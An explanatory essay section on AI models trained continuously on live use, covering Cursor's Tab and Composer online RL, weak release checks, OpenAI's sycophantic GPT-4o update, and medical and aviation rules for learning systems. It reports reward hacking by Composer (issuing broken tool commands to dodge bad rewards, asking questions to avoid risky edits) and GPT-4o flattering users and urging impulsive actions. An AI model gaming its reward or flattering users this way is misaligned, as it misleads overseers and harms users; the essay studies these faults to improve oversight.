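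Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the company trains it on users' reactions. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earn a high reward. In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

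0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion is therefore worth making only when p is above 25 per cent. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. The two changes almost cancel out (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so users accepted about as many suggestions as before but rejected far fewer.

This method needs reactions to the current version, because its calculation is valid only for suggestions made by the model being trained. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. A long release check would therefore slow training as well as the release.

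*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks, in which a new version can reach users every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from live use, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs the new version on stored tests and releases it if there are no significant regressions. In a trial that compared versions on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

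At that pace, 100 releases take about three weeks. The post does not define a significant regression. If the check blocks only statistically significant declines, again at the 5 per cent level, and the standard error is 1 point, an update that is really 1 point worse passes about 74 per cent of the time. Such a check approves an update unless there is evidence of a decline, whereas the rules that Feng and colleagues tested require evidence that the update is acceptable. If each version is also compared only with the one before it, small losses can accumulate as they did under the latest-version rule.

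Training on live use produced two faults in Composer that the team had to correct:

- The training process discarded any attempt in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. On tasks it was likely to fail, the model learned to issue broken commands, which spared it a bad reward. The team began counting these attempts as failures.
- The reward depended partly on the edits the model made, with no penalty for code it did not write. The model learned to ask clarifying questions in place of risky edits, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply. The team noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

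The second fault appeared in how often the model gave each kind of reply. It would be hard to find by judging replies one at a time, because a clarifying question is often the right reply.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to hide in live use than in simulation, because real users notice when the model fails to help. This is plausible for code, which either works or does not, but less convincing for faults that users like.

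### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed review. Results on stored test questions generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company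 gave more weight to the good measurements than to the testers' unease and released the update.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger trial or a stricter statistical threshold would probably not have stopped this update, because the trial measured whether users liked the model. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training rewarded much the same thing that the trial measured. An error budget only limits mistakes about the quantities that developers test.

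OpenAI had also tested several changes separately before combining them. In its early assessment, each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. If three changes each add 2 points to a sycophancy score and the highest acceptable score is 5, each change passes alone but the combination fails with a score of 6.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking releases on testers' judgement even when the measurements look good, and planned to let some users volunteer to test new versions early. The testers' unease was justified in this case, but OpenAI does not report how often testers have felt the same about updates that turned out well, so it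 is unclear how many good updates such a veto would stop.

### Rules for systems that learn in use

Regulators mostly accept planned updates but have made little provision for networks that change continuously. In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device can ask the FDA to review future changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends that the plan contain three things:

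- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

After the FDA reviews the plan together with the device, the manufacturer does not need a new submission for each change the plan describes. The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. Because the plan has to describe changes in advance, it suits periodic retraining for a known purpose better than a network that adapts to whatever data it receives.

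China's medical regulator has been stricter. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that the regulator did not allow devices to learn while in use. Manufacturers could retrain their software on new data without a new submission only if its performance did not differ significantly from that of the last registered version. Comparing each update with the registered version makes it easier to notice when small changes add up.

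The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs (feedback loops). For example, a lender never finds out whether the applicants its model rejected would have repaid, so retraining the model on its own decisions can entrench a mistake. Under Article 43, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment. One of the Act's recitals adds that monitoring after release should help providers deal faster with risks from systems that continue to learn.

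The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

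In the EU, aviation mostly falls under its own legislation, which will eventually have requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, including the rule on feedback loops. In the United States, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) sets out NASA's advice to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies civil aircraft. It concentrates on networks with frozen weights. Engineers can still use data gathered in service to train a new network offline, which then replaces the old one. This approach would suit the F-15's pre-trained network, but not the one that learned in flight.
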